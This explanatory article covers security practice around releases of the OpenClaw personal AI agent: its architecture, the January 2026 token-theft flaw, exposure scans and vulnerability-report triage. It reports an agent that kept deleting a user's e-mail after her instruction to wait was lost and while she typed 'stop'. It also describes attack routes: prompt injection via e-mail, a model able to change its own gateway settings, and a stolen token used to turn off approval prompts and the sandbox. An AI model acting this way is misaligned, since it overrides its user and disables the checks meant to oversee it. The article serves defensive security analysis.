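# Security practice in releases of personal AI agents

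## What a personal AI agent is and what its releases must protect

A personal AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks on one person's devices and accounts. Besides replying in text as a chatbot does, it reads the user's messages and files, runs commands on their computer, and sends mail or changes bookings in their name, sometimes on a schedule and with nobody watching. The user usually talks to it through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram.

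The best-documented example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. Its code and release notes are public, so outsiders can often trace how a flaw entered the program and which version removed it. In February 2026, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that "Claw" was turning into a term for the whole category.

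### History of OpenClaw

- 24 November 2025: Steinberger publishes the first code under the name Warelay, a command-line tool that relays WhatsApp messages. It becomes CLAWDIS on 3 December and Clawdbot in early January.
- 27 January 2026: Clawdbot becomes Moltbot, after trademark complaints from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models.
- 30 January 2026: Moltbot becomes OpenClaw.
- 14 February 2026: Steinberger announces that he is joining OpenAI and that an independent foundation will take over the project.
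- July 2026: a nonprofit foundation is running the project by version 2026.7.2, according to Amplifying's *OpenClaw*, a profile on a site that tracks AI agents.
- 30 August 2026: the foundation releases version 2.0, numbered 2026.8.1.
- 10 November 2026: version 2026.11.3 appears. It is the newest stable release in Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026), a collection last updated the next day.

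Accounts of the early names differ. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) gives Clawdbot as the name at first release. Willison's longer sequence of names comes from the project's git history, which is better evidence because it is a dated log of every change to the project's files. Most users arrived late enough to know only Clawdbot, Moltbot and OpenClaw, so they remember two renamings.

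OpenClaw attracted attention quickly. On 15 February 2026, Willison reported that it had 196,000 stars, which are bookmarks on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. He also reported 10,000 commits (recorded changes to the code) from 600 contributors. By 17 April, its GitHub page showed 359,370 stars and 73,120 forks, which are copies that other developers make to work on. Star counts measure attention better than use, because people can star a project with one click without installing the program.

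The pace of change matters more for security. In the post *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, Hannes Rudolph (2026), the foundation's community manager, counted 106 releases in the 230 days before work on version 2.0 interrupted the regular releases for nearly seven weeks. During those 230 days, a program with access to its users' mail had a new version about every two days.

### One request, from chat message to command

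Rudolph gives an everyday example of a request to the agent. A user's brother asks by iMessage which iPad the user bought for their father, and the user tells the agent to find the answer and send it to the brother. Suppose the user types this request into Telegram. The request's route, described below, follows Suwansathit and colleagues' April 2026 description of the program.

The message arrives at the channel system, which has one adapter for each chat service. The Telegram adapter checks the sender against an allowlist. An allowlist names the permitted senders, commands or addresses, and the program refuses everything else. By default, a message from a stranger triggers a pairing request that the owner must approve with a code, according to OpenClaw's README, the project's introductory page.

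The message then goes from the adapter to the gateway, the OpenClaw process that authenticates connections and passes messages between the chat apps, the model and the machine. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, one gateway runs on each host computer and holds all the chat connections. The owner's control programs (a Mac app, a command line and a web page) also connect to it, as do nodes, the computers and phones on which the agent can act. By default, the gateway accepts connections only from programs on the same machine.

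The agent runtime then gathers what the model will read, a stage that OpenClaw's *Agent loop* calls context assembly. For this request, the context holds the user's message, the earlier conversation from the memory system, a file of standing instructions, and the installed skills. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that the model reads to learn how to do a task, in this case perhaps searching a mailbox. Users install skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. ClawHub also carries plugins, which are code packages that run as part of OpenClaw and add functions to it.

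The runtime sends the whole context to the model, which may run at a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI or on the user's own hardware. The model cannot run anything itself, so it returns a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and its inputs. Here the call is for a shell command (a line of text that the operating system executes) that searches the mailbox for "iPad".

The runtime intercepts the tool call. It performs some actions itself, such as reading a file or fetching a web page, and forwards shell commands through the gateway to local execution, a privileged process on the user's machine. Local execution compares the text of the command with an allowlist, checks whether the owner has approved it, and runs it. If the owner has set up a sandbox, the command runs inside a container that limits what it can reach. Otherwise it runs directly on the machine with full access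 to files and other programs.

These checks are loose by default. Commands run on the host without an approval prompt, and the main conversation is not sandboxed, unless the owner changes the settings. A trust model is a project's written statement of whom it trusts with what, and therefore what it counts as a vulnerability. OpenClaw's *Trust model* classifies the missing prompt as an intentional choice for a single trusted operator, not as a vulnerability by itself.

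The search prints the matching e-mails, and the runtime adds their text to the context. The model picks out the receipt and emits another tool call, which sends the brother his answer. The program saves the session, so the exchange is available as memory next time.

What each component can reach, and so what an attacker would gain by controlling it, varies a good deal:

| Component | What it can reach |
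|---|---|
| Channel system | Incoming and outgoing messages on the connected chat accounts |
| Gateway | Every component that connects through it, including pending command approvals |
| Skills and plugins | The model's context, with the same standing as the owner's instructions; plugins also add running code |
| Agent runtime | Logins for model accounts, files, web pages, the sandbox |
| Memory | Past conversations and standing instructions |
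| Model provider | Everything in the context, including the text of mail and files |
| Local execution | The user's files, programs and network, or only the container if a sandbox is on |

Suwansathit and colleagues rank the gateway as the riskiest of these surfaces because whoever controls it can reach everything connected to it. A flaw in January 2026 exposed the gateway's access token, which was enough to take control of the installation.

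### How its releases differ from ordinary app updates

Suwansathit and colleagues write that the code determines behavior in a conventional application. A reviewer can read a calendar app's code and work out what the app will do with a given input. In an agent, the code supplies tools and the model's output selects among them, so the same version of the agent can act differently with another model, another skill or a longer conversation.

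Willison recounted a case from February 2026 that involved no attacker. Summer Yue told her OpenClaw agent to go through an inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and take no action until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the step that condenses a long conversation to fit the model's limits, and by her account the condensed version omitted her instruction. The agent kept running commands to delete mail while she typed "Stop don't do anything" on her phone, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. Her instruction to wait was only text in the context, and nothing in the program enforced it. A test with a short conversation would not have exposed this problem, and a code review for faulty access checks might well have missed it too.

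Untrusted text also reaches the model during normal work. The channel system's allowlist controls who may message the agent, but anyone could have sent the e-mails that the search returned. Prompt injection is text in a web page, message or file that the model obeys as if the user had written it. An attacker can try this by e-mail without passing the sender check, and if the model complies, the resulting tool call looks like any other to the rest of the program. Suwansathit and colleagues treat this corruption of the context as a separate stage of attack and found no counterpart for it in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

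The paper's own figures give some reason to doubt how much of the danger is new. It classifies 470 advisories about OpenClaw from 31 January to 15 April 2026. An advisory is a record of one reported vulnerability, which the project keeps on GitHub and publishes if it confirms the report. Only 11 fell under the model's context, while 240 fell under the gateway's connections and the chat adapters. Many of those 240 were failures to establish who was sending a message or what a connection was allowed to do, problems that security reviewers knew well before language models. The count probably understates prompt injection, since an advisory normally needs a specific defect that somebody can repair, and a model's tendency to follow stray instructions isn't one. Still, many of the reported defects were of a kind that conventional code review looks for.

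An ordinary defect can do more harm in a personal agent because the program holds the keys and passwords for the user's chat accounts, mail and model subscriptions. Releasebot lists a fix in version 2026.11.3 that stops two kinds of helper program from inheriting gateway secrets unrelated to their work. Many programs pass too much to their helpers, but in a personal agent the excess access can let a helper read someone's mail or write in their name.

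An update can also change what the agent may do, or who may instruct it, without the owner's approval. OpenClaw's maintenance tool, Doctor, repairs a user's settings. Version 2026.9.37, also from 10 November 2026, fixed a fault in how Doctor handled group chats. If an owner had deliberately left a group's allowlist empty, Doctor could fill it with fallback senders, letting in people the owner had shut out. The same version stopped OpenClaw from automatically attaching photos and screenshots from a user's connected devices to its replies. Both changes concern permissions that an owner would expect to decide, though they would be easy to miss in a long list of fixes.

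The agent itself can change the settings. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a high-severity flaw in how OpenClaw restricted such changes. OpenClaw lets the model edit part of the gateway's configuration through a tool call. Before version 2026.4.23, a denylist blocked changes to certain settings and allowed all others, so a new feature could add a sensitive setting that was not on the list. Since the fix, the model may adjust only a few settings for prompts, models and when the agent answers a mention, and the program rejects any other change. The entry gives as the reason that OpenClaw's security model does not treat the model as a trusted party, even when the owner is giving it orders. Only the people behind a gateway are trusted, and OpenClaw's security guidance assumes that they are one operator or a team whose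 members trust each other.

### Review, repair and delivery

Around each release, maintainers of such a program must review the new version, fix the security problems left over from earlier ones, and deliver the update safely.

Review before release means looking for flaws before users receive the code. The volume of changes makes this difficult. Version 2026.9.1, the update after 2.0, contained 1,186 pull requests (proposed changes that the maintainers accepted) from 281 contributors, according to OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026). At ten minutes each, one reviewer would need about five working weeks to read them. A project that changes this quickly has to automate much of its review or choose which changes a person should read. The permission changes described above show how easily important ones could go unnoticed. What happened to Yue's inbox is a reason to also test the agent's behavior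 in conditions close to real use.

Technical debt is future work that a project creates by shipping code that is quick to write but hard to maintain. Security debt consists of known or latent weaknesses that remain in shipped software because the developers put off fixing or finding them, and it builds up when review falls behind. Many confirmed vulnerabilities receive a CVE, a public identifier that lets users and security tools refer to the same flaw, but latent weaknesses have no identifier until somebody finds them. Reducing security debt therefore takes more than closing each report. The maintainers fixed the settings flaw by replacing the denylist with an allowlist instead of adding the missing entries, so the fix also covers settings that do not exist yet.

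A fix protects nobody until it reaches users' machines, and delivering it carries risks too. OpenClaw reaches most of its users through npm, the public registry for JavaScript programs. Users can follow one of several release channels, or streams of versions, such as stable or beta. Extended-stable is a monthly channel for people who want security and reliability fixes without most of the new features. On 10 November 2026 the project published on all three: 2026.11.3 as stable, a beta of 2026.11.5, and 2026.9.37 for extended-stable, built on code from the end of September. To support the older line, developers backport fixes, which means applying fixes from newer code to an older version. Both 2026.11.3 and 2026.9.37 include a fix for how the program handles the saved certificate it uses to recognize a connected device. If someone leaves the fingerprint field blank, the program now keeps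 that certificate instead of discarding it.

Users also need a way to check that the package they download is the one the maintainers built. The notes for both versions include a checksum, which lets users confirm that the file matches the one on the registry. They can't tell from a checksum whether an intruder published that file. Provenance, signed evidence of which source code and build process produced a package, is meant to help them check this. Speed is a tradeoff for users as well as maintainers, because an installation that updates itself within the hour would get a broken or malicious version as early as it gets security fixes.

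## The January 2026 flaw that gave away control of OpenClaw

CVE-2026-25253 was a flaw in OpenClaw's Control UI, the web page where an owner manages the gateway. If the owner clicked a hostile link, the Control UI could send an attacker the gateway's token, the secret that identifies a connection as the owner's. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the official record, lists every version before 2026.1.29 as affected. OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), which carries the text of the project's advisory, gives it a severity of 8.8 out of 10.

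### The missing check

The Control UI runs in the owner's browser and needs a gateway's address to connect. It normally used the address in its saved settings, but it also accepted one from the link that opened the page. OpenClaw's *Control UI* describes this as a convenience for developers who want to debug with the page on one computer and the gateway on another. The released program accepted an address from a link created by anyone.

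The security company depthfirst found the flaw with an automated code scanner. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) traces it through three files. (RCE, or remote code execution, is the ability to run commands on someone else's computer.) The first file read the gateway address from the link and saved it, the second opened a connection as soon as the settings changed, and the third put the stored token into the opening message. Together, they sent the token to whatever server the link named. Each step is reasonable on its own, so a reviewer who read one file at a time could easily have approved all three.

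The page connected to the new address without the owner's confirmation. Since version 2026.1.29, it shows the address and waits for the owner to confirm before connecting, though the owner may click through the dialog without reading it. According to OpenClaw's *Changelog*, version 2026.2.3 also required explicit credentials whenever someone overrides the gateway address. Related faults remained elsewhere. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) describes a tool that accepted gateway addresses too freely until version 2026.2.14, and its *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp* (2026) describes a Mac app that put the token into a link.

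### How a website could reach a local gateway

By default the gateway listens only on the loopback address, which a computer uses to connect to itself. A thief elsewhere on the internet cannot reach that address, so a stolen token should have been useless against most installations. But the owner's browser runs on the same machine as the gateway and runs code from the websites the owner visits.

Browsers defend against this with the same-origin policy, which stops a page on one site from freely exchanging data with another site or with a local program. But the policy doesn't cover WebSockets, the two-way connections that the gateway uses. For those, the browser reports which site the request came from, and the server decides whether to accept it. OpenClaw's gateway didn't check where requests came from, so a hostile page could connect to the visitor's gateway through the visitor's browser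 and present the token it had just obtained. Mav Levin, the depthfirst researcher named in CyberInsider's *Critical 1-click RCE bug in OpenClaw enables full system takeover*, found this second gap and combined it with the first.

In describing the fix, OSV and depthfirst mention only the confirmation step, not a check on the requesting site. The confirmation stops the attack at its start, because a website that reaches the gateway can't log in without a token. Browser makers may eventually close this route for every local program. Branquinho (2026), in *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours*, noted that Chrome 144, then the current version, did not by default ask users before a website contacted their local network, but expected this to change soon.

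### What the token allowed

OpenClaw's token gave administrator rights over a program that was already logged in to many accounts, whereas a stolen web session usually lets a thief act in only one account, within the limits of that site. Depending on what the owner had connected, the thief could read, for example, text messages and keys for the payment service Stripe, according to depthfirst.

An intruder can also use the agent itself to carry out an attack. MITRE (2026) examined a related case from 25 January, in which a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. The researcher could read credentials for connected applications in the configuration file. The researcher also got the agent to use its skills by typing requests into the chat, and obtained root access (full administrative control) inside the agent's container.

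The developers had built the approval prompts and the sandbox to restrain the model, but someone who stole the token could turn both off, because it carried permission to change these settings through the gateway's interface. Levin demonstrated this by switching off the prompts and moving commands from the container to the host, which required no defect in the sandbox.

A stolen token could still work after the owner installed the fix, until the owner replaced it. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) therefore advised users who had visited untrusted sites to replace their tokens and credentials and to check the logs for unexpected settings changes or commands. As of 4 February, the university knew of no confirmed widespread exploitation.

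### Discovery, fix and disclosure

Two companies found the flaw independently. The other was Ethiack, where Branquinho works, and its timeline is the more detailed:

- 26 January 2026: Ethiack points Hackian, its automated penetration tester, at an OpenClaw installation of its own at 13:21 UTC. Hackian confirms the flaw at 15:05, and the company reports it to the maintainers at 18:02.
- 27 January: Ethiack submits a pull request, as the maintainers had asked.
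- 28 January: the fix enters the main code at 21:32 UTC, just over two days after the report.
- 29 January: Ethiack's public account carries this date.
- 30 January: the maintainers release version 2026.1.29, according to uinat's *OpenClaw one-click RCE vulnerability*.
- 1 February: depthfirst publishes its report, and MITRE publishes the CVE record.
- 2 February: GitHub adds the advisory to its reviewed database.

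Levin's report gives no discovery date but acknowledges that someone else had reported the same bug. NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US national vulnerability database, links to both companies' reports. Some later summaries, such as Securonix's *OpenClaw Threat Intelligence Report*, credit only Levin. The University of Toronto's notice dates the first public disclosure to a SecurityWeek article of 3 February, but both finders had already published by then.

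It is less clear whether the details became public before the fix was on npm. Ethiack's account links to working exploit code and is dated one day before the release. However, it uses the name OpenClaw throughout, which the project adopted on 30 January, so somebody must have edited the page after its stated date. The exploit code may also have been added later.

### What the internet scans counted

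Several companies searched the internet for computers that answer as an OpenClaw installation would:

- 31 January: Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports more than 21,000 publicly exposed instances.
- 27 January to 8 February: Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reports that the security-ratings company Bitsight observed more than 30,000 over the period.
- About 9 February: SecurityScorecard, another ratings company, finds 40,214 instances at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. A news report on the same research, *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, gives the far higher total in its headline.
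- Late March: Etay Maor of the network security company Cato Networks looks up the number on Censys during an interview and reads out "almost half a million", up from 230,000 a week earlier, according to Claw Times.
- 31 March: Censys confirms 63,070 live instances, according to CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

SecurityScorecard's totals vary partly because reporters took them from a count that kept changing. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* links to a dashboard that updates every 15 minutes. Securonix quotes 42,900 addresses and 40,214 instances together, but the two figures appear to come from different times. New installations alone probably don't explain the jump to 135,000. A broader search seems a more likely explanation.

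Both late-March figures come from Censys data, but Maor's is about eight times the other. The lower figure, 63,070, counts hosts that responded to active probes and that Censys identified by how the application behaved. Maor read out a search total, and a broad search can match old records, duplicates or other programs. The lower figure is therefore better evidence of how many installations were running. CyberDesserts also found that exposure had fallen sharply since February, whereas Maor's figures would mean it had doubled in a week.

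In most of these counts, "exposed" meant visible from the internet, and a visible control page may still require a password. Misconfigured installations are a narrower group. Tenable's *Agentic AI Security* describes owners who had left the page public without a password. SecurityScorecard also tried to count vulnerable installations. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the company flagged 12,812 as open to remote code execution and 63% of observed deployments as vulnerable. Since 12,812 is about 45% of the addresses, or 32% of the instances, the 63% must rest on a looser definition or a different reading. The company also linked 549 instances to earlier breach activity, though this does not establish that attackers got in through OpenClaw.

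None of these totals is an estimate of how many people CVE-2026-25253 put at risk. The flaw also worked against installations that listened only on loopback, which internet scans cannot detect, and according to depthfirst, most users ran OpenClaw that way. Installations that scans could detect were safe from this flaw if they already had version 2026.1.29.

### How quickly users installed the fix

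Nobody appears to have published data on how quickly users moved to 2026.1.29. The closest figure is SecurityScorecard's count of 12,812 installations, about ten days after the release. That count was taken once and covers only visible machines, and other flaws may account for some of it. Claw Times wrote that most administrators had not updated but gave no figure. The Openclaw Newsletter reported 823,000 weekly npm downloads in February, but download totals include automated builds and repeat installations, and they don't show which version each machine runs.

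There is reason to suspect that owners were slow to install the fix. OpenClaw had no built-in automatic updater for npm installations until version 2026.2.22, and even then it was off by default (OpenClaw, 2026). In a fork's copy of the changelog, the entry for 2026.1.29 does not mention the gateway-address flaw, so an owner who read only that entry would not have known to hurry. The same version renamed the npm package and removed the option to run a gateway without a password or token. Either change could break a working installation, which gave cautious owners a reason to wait. A separate release containing only the security fix would have avoided this problem.

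### Version 2026.2.12 and the defaults at launch

Version 2026.2.12 came about two weeks later, and the newsletter promoted it as having more than 40 security fixes. VPNCentral's *OpenClaw 2026.2.12 Release Patches 40+ Vulnerabilities in AI Agents* reported these as 40 vulnerabilities. OpenClaw's release notes support a smaller number. Seven entries carry a security label, and perhaps five more plainly concern security. Some of these entries bundle several changes, so a count of 40 individual patches is possible, but VPNCentral's list of key fixes also includes task scheduler repairs that concern reliability rather than security.

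The changes to default behavior are more informative than the total. Together with two earlier versions, the release reversed several choices that had favored easy setup:

| Version | Earlier behavior | New default |
|---|---|---|
| 2026.1.29 | An owner could run the gateway with no login | The gateway requires a token, a password or an identity from the private-network service Tailscale |
| 2026.2.9 | A connection that requested no particular permissions received administrator rights | It receives none |
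| 2026.2.9 | The listener for incoming Telegram events accepted connections from other machines | It accepts only local connections |
| 2026.2.12 | Local programs could control the agent's browser without logging in | They need a token, which OpenClaw generates if none exists |
| 2026.2.12 | An outside service sending an event could choose which conversation it joined | OpenClaw refuses unless the owner allows it |

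Version 2026.2.12 also blocked a way to make the gateway fetch files from internal network addresses, limited repeated login attempts by outside services, and stopped using names supplied by skills as file paths. It began to label text from the agent's browser as untrusted. The label may make prompt injection less likely to succeed, but the model can still ignore it.

Several of the old defaults treated a connection from the same machine as if it came from the owner. Version 2026.2.12 also fixed a flaw of this kind that did not depend on a browser. BlueBubbles, a bridge to Apple's iMessage, sends incoming messages to OpenClaw. According to GitLab, OpenClaw accepted any such request from the local address without checking the password. Many owners of internet-facing installations put a reverse proxy, a program that receives outside traffic and passes it on, in front of the gateway. When the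 proxy ran on the same machine, a stranger's request arrived from the local address, and OpenClaw accepted it as genuine.

These choices are easier to understand in a tool that one programmer wrote to relay his own WhatsApp messages. They became a problem once thousands of people installed it on servers. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) treats CVE-2026-25253 as an example of insecure defaults and excessive privileges, and concludes that users need to configure agents rigorously. The paper is right about privileges, but careful configuration would not have been enough in January. An owner who kept the gateway on loopback, set a strong token and turned on the sandbox could still have lost control of the agent by clicking a link.

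## How OpenClaw handled 1,309 vulnerability reports

OpenClaw's maintainers received many other reports while they were fixing the January token flaw. In OpenClaw's early May post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, Steinberger reported that the project received 1,309 advisories through GitHub between 10 January and 30 April 2026. It published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid.

### What the totals show

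The period is 111 days, so just under 12 reports arrived on an average day. Maintainers rejected reports marked critical far more often than the rest:

| | All reports | Marked critical | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,309 | 109 | 1,200 |
| Published | 535 (41%) | 14 (13%) | 521 (43%) |
| Closed as invalid | 746 (57%) | 95 (87%) | 651 (54%) |
| Neither | 28 (2%) | 0 | 28 (2%) |

The last 28 were presumably still waiting for a decision or a fix. Steinberger concludes from the critical reports that the most alarming claims were the least reliable. The gap is large, but the way GitHub records severity may exaggerate it. Under the maintainers' instructions, a report that describes a real flaw but overstates the danger should stay open with a narrower claim. If the maintainers also lower its rating on GitHub, it no longer counts as critical, while a rejected report probably keeps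 the rating its author chose.

The same instructions, OpenClaw's *Security Triage*, also let maintainers close a report because it duplicates an earlier one or because they fixed the flaw before any release contained it. The 746 "invalid" reports could therefore include some that described real flaws. Outsiders can't check how many did, because GitHub shows the public only the advisories that a project publishes.

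Most of the 535 published advisories describe flaws that a newer version has already fixed, so the total is not a count of unpatched flaws. It also doesn't show how many flaws attackers exploited. *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) describes an independent tracker that added fixed-version data after researchers warned that people could mistake advisory counts for unpatched flaws.

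Publication was fastest in late winter. In *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, Fort, chief scientist of AISLE, which uses AI to search for flaws, counted 73 published advisories in mid-February. Gooding counted 255 by 10 March, an increase of about eight a day. From then until the end of April, the rate was five to six a day. The slowdown fits Steinberger's statement that fewer reports were coming in. He credits hardening, though some researchers may have moved on to other programs.

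Steinberger has also given a higher daily rate. AI Engineer's *State of the Claw* (2026), a summary of a talk from that spring, lists 1,142 reports, or about 16.6 a day. At that rate, 1,142 reports would take about 69 days, so he probably left out the quiet first weeks of January.

OpenClaw does not appear to have published a later total of reports received. Radical Notion's *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities*, a page that tracks CVE records, listed 401 for OpenClaw in early June. None was in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, though 11 had a publicly known exploit. A September audit by the security company Trail of Bits added 27 advisories and 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026).

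### A process built for a few reports a year

Security reports used to be rare enough that maintainers could stop other work, reproduce the problem, fix it and release a new version. "Five times a year was annoying; fifteen times a day breaks the process," Steinberger wrote. Even at an hour per report, assessing 12 a day would be more than one person's full-time job, not counting the time to write fixes. In the spring talk, he said that reports rarely came with useful fixes and that hurried fixes could break the product.

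The maintainers needed a quick and consistent way to decide which reports deserved that effort. They used SECURITY.md, which sets out OpenClaw's trust model and rules for reporting flaws. According to the file's history, the heading of its out-of-scope section dates from 30 January 2026. An early version excluded only three things: exposure to the public internet, uses that the documentation advises against, and prompt injection. OpenClaw's *Security Policy*, a fuller version from early 2026, has ten exclusions.

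The longer list added reasons to reject reports, but it also narrowed one. The early version excluded all prompt injection attacks, while the later one no longer excludes those in which the injected text also gets past a login, a tool policy or a sandbox. A researcher who can show that a hostile e-mail led the model to escape its sandbox therefore has a valid report.

OpenClaw also began to expect more from reporters. To get the fastest decision, they must identify the faulty lines of code, name the version they tested, supply a working demonstration, and explain which boundary the flaw crosses. OpenClaw says it demands reports from people who understand the issue partly because of the volume of AI-generated scanner findings.

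### One trusted person per agent

Most of the exclusions follow from the rule that each agent serves one trusted person. OpenClaw treats anyone who can log in to a gateway as its owner. It keeps a separate session for each conversation, but only so that messages reach the right one, and sessions do not protect one user's information from other users.

If several people in a Slack workspace can message the same agent, each can direct it to do anything it has permission to do. One person could have it read a file that only another was supposed to see. For people who don't trust each other, OpenClaw recommends separate gateways under separate operating system accounts, and preferably on separate machines.

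The project later relaxed the wording, and by September 2026 OpenClaw's *Security trust model* also allowed a team whose members trust each other to share a gateway. Teams can assign roles that limit what each member's connection can do. The roles are meant to prevent accidents, and OpenClaw doesn't promise that they will stop a hostile colleague. By default, an agent running outside a sandbox can search every session on its gateway, including other users' transcripts.

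OpenClaw does not trust the model either, so it accepts reports in which the model bypasses a control that should have stopped it. One example is the settings flaw fixed in version 2026.4.23.

### From report to published advisory

The triage instructions and OpenClaw's incident-response guidance together describe this procedure:

1. A maintainer identifies the affected component and compares the report with SECURITY.md. If the attacker would already need control of the owner's computer or settings, the report is usually out of scope.
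2. The maintainer checks whether the flaw exists in the latest release. A repair in the development code is not enough to close the report, because users don't have it yet.
3. The maintainer looks for a demonstrated way across a boundary and reproduces it on supported releases and on the newest code.
4. The maintainer closes the report, keeps it open, or keeps it open with a narrower claim. An AI assistant can follow the instructions and draft the reply, which a maintainer then posts.
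5. Developers write a patch and a regression test, an automated check that fails if the same flaw returns. They release fixes for critical and high-severity flaws as fast as practical, and put the rest into the normal release cycle.
6. The project publishes an advisory, tells the reporter the outcome, and requests a CVE where it considers one appropriate.

Checking the trust model before reproducing the flaw saves time, because reading a document takes less work than rebuilding someone else's test setup. But if the trust model is wrong, or a reviewer reads it carelessly, a report can be closed before anyone has tried the attack.

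Maintainers must also consider what users would lose from a fix. The instructions favor fixes that keep existing uses working, unless the boundary requires blocking them. Steinberger acknowledged that OpenClaw nonetheless removed some conveniences for people who ran it on a single home computer, to protect against threats that mostly affect shared installations.

The last step could still leave companies that use OpenClaw unaware of a flaw. Gooding reported that the vulnerability-tracking firm VulnCheck had found 170 OpenClaw advisories without CVE numbers. VulnCheck contacted two maintainers, and the one who replied said that GitHub's own advisories were fine for the time being. Many corporate scanners search only for CVE numbers, so a company could have run a vulnerable version without an alert, even though the maintainers had fixed the flaw and published an advisory.

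### Two invented reports

Suppose Maria runs an agent that only she is allowed to message. A stranger changes their display name in the chat app to match hers, asks the agent for her recent conversations, and receives them. A researcher who finds this flaw using a test account reports it with the version number, the lines of code that compare names, and a working demonstration.

The stranger had no permission to message the agent, so the report concerns a boundary recognized in SECURITY.md. The maintainer finds the faulty comparison in the latest release and reproduces the result. The report is valid, and its severity is high or critical depending on how much the stranger must know or do first. Developers change the check to use the permanent account number, which a user can't edit, and add a test to confirm that a renamed account fails the check. They release the fix and publish the advisory.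 AISLE reported a real flaw with the same cause in OpenClaw's adapter for the chat service Nextcloud Talk, and the advisory for that flaw is rated high.

Now suppose Maria lets her colleague Tom use the same agent. Tom asks for Maria's conversations, and the agent gives them to him. Another researcher reports this as a critical privacy breach, with an equally careful demonstration.

The maintainer can reproduce this too, but closes the report. Maria gave Tom access, and under the trust model it is expected behavior that operators who share a gateway can see each other's data. The maintainer would probably recommend a second gateway. Maria has lost the same information in both cases, and she may not see why only the first counts as a vulnerability.

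### The dispute over the trust model

Maintainers argue that many reports describe intended behavior. Steinberger gives examples of reports that the agent runs commands, that plugins execute code, or that a setting labelled dangerous is dangerous. He makes a similar objection to the *Agents of Chaos* study, whose agents ran with their guardrails disabled.

He also objects to severity scores that ignore how people use the program. According to AI Engineer, he discussed a flaw with the maximum score that affected only devices with reduced permissions, which he said hardly anyone used. He dismissed another alarm about remote execution, saying it worked only if the owner exposed the gateway token against the project's advice. If he meant the January flaw, he was wrong, because it also worked against gateways that followed the recommended local setup.

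Critics reply that many users' situations are more complex than the trust model assumes. The security company CertiK (2026) concluded that OpenClaw had assumed a trusted local environment and that real installations quickly became more complex. Fort wrote in February that companies were putting the agent into shared workspaces and customer services while its security model was still unfinished. CertiK and Fort's company both have a commercial interest in finding security problems, but the internet scans described earlier partly support them, since tens of thousands of owners had exposed the program to the internet against the instructions in SECURITY.md.

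*Eight Critical Bugs, One Day* (2026) offers some support to each side. On 19 March, a researcher using the name coygeek filed eight public reports, each with a proposed fix and a comparison with SECURITY.md. The post concludes that OpenClaw had identified the right boundaries but did not enforce them everywhere. In one case, an owner who turned off the gateway's login because another program handled it also turned off the login for the agent's browser. Yet at least four of the flaws were harmless on a default local installation, so the reports' ratings of 9.0 or more were a poor guide to the danger for a typical home user.

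Maintainers do not appear to have used the exclusions to dismiss every inconvenient report. The BlueBubbles flaw mattered mainly to owners with internet-facing gateways, a setup that SECURITY.md rules out, but the project still published it with a high severity rating. However, this evidence comes from reports they accepted. Without access to the closed files, it is impossible to tell whether they rejected similar ones.

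The critics' better argument is about the risk to people who never file reports. OpenClaw's documentation lists common misreadings, including the belief that separate sessions isolate users from one another. If people who inspect code for flaws make that mistake, an ordinary owner who shares an agent with relatives may well make it too. Closing a report can be the right decision about the code and still leave a risk that a clearer warning or a safer default would reduce.

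The question became more pressing with version 2.0 in August, which added shared cloud sessions for several people. Its new sandbox for untrusted code was off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register. But in GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), maintainers recalled that users complained about tighter restrictions on what the agent could do in its workspace.

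### AI-written reports and the end of curl's bug bounty

Steinberger compares OpenClaw's experience with that of curl, a data-transfer program built into phones, cars and many other devices. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a February talk by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. He estimated that about one in six security reports used to describe a real flaw, but that the share had fallen to one in 20 or 30. One AI-written report from May 2025 was about a function that did not exist in curl and included fabricated output from a debugging tool. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it.

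curl paid between $500 and $10,000 for a confirmed flaw, and Stenberg suspected that the money attracted careless reporters. He tried making them disclose their use of AI, banning them, and shaming them in public. None of this worked well enough, and *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced that payments would stop on 31 January.

OpenClaw had no bounty to close, and Steinberger believes its reporters want reputation, since a CVE in such a famous project looks good on a résumé. Money probably did not fully explain the reports to curl either. A member of Stenberg's audience said reports had risen at least sixfold at a project that had never paid for them.

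In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the worthless reports to curl had stopped, although nearly all reports now involved AI. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities. Better reports still take time to check, and in July the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes their relief at being able to review features and fix documentation again. A pause like this would have been harder to justify at OpenClaw, which was publishing five to six advisories a day in March and April.

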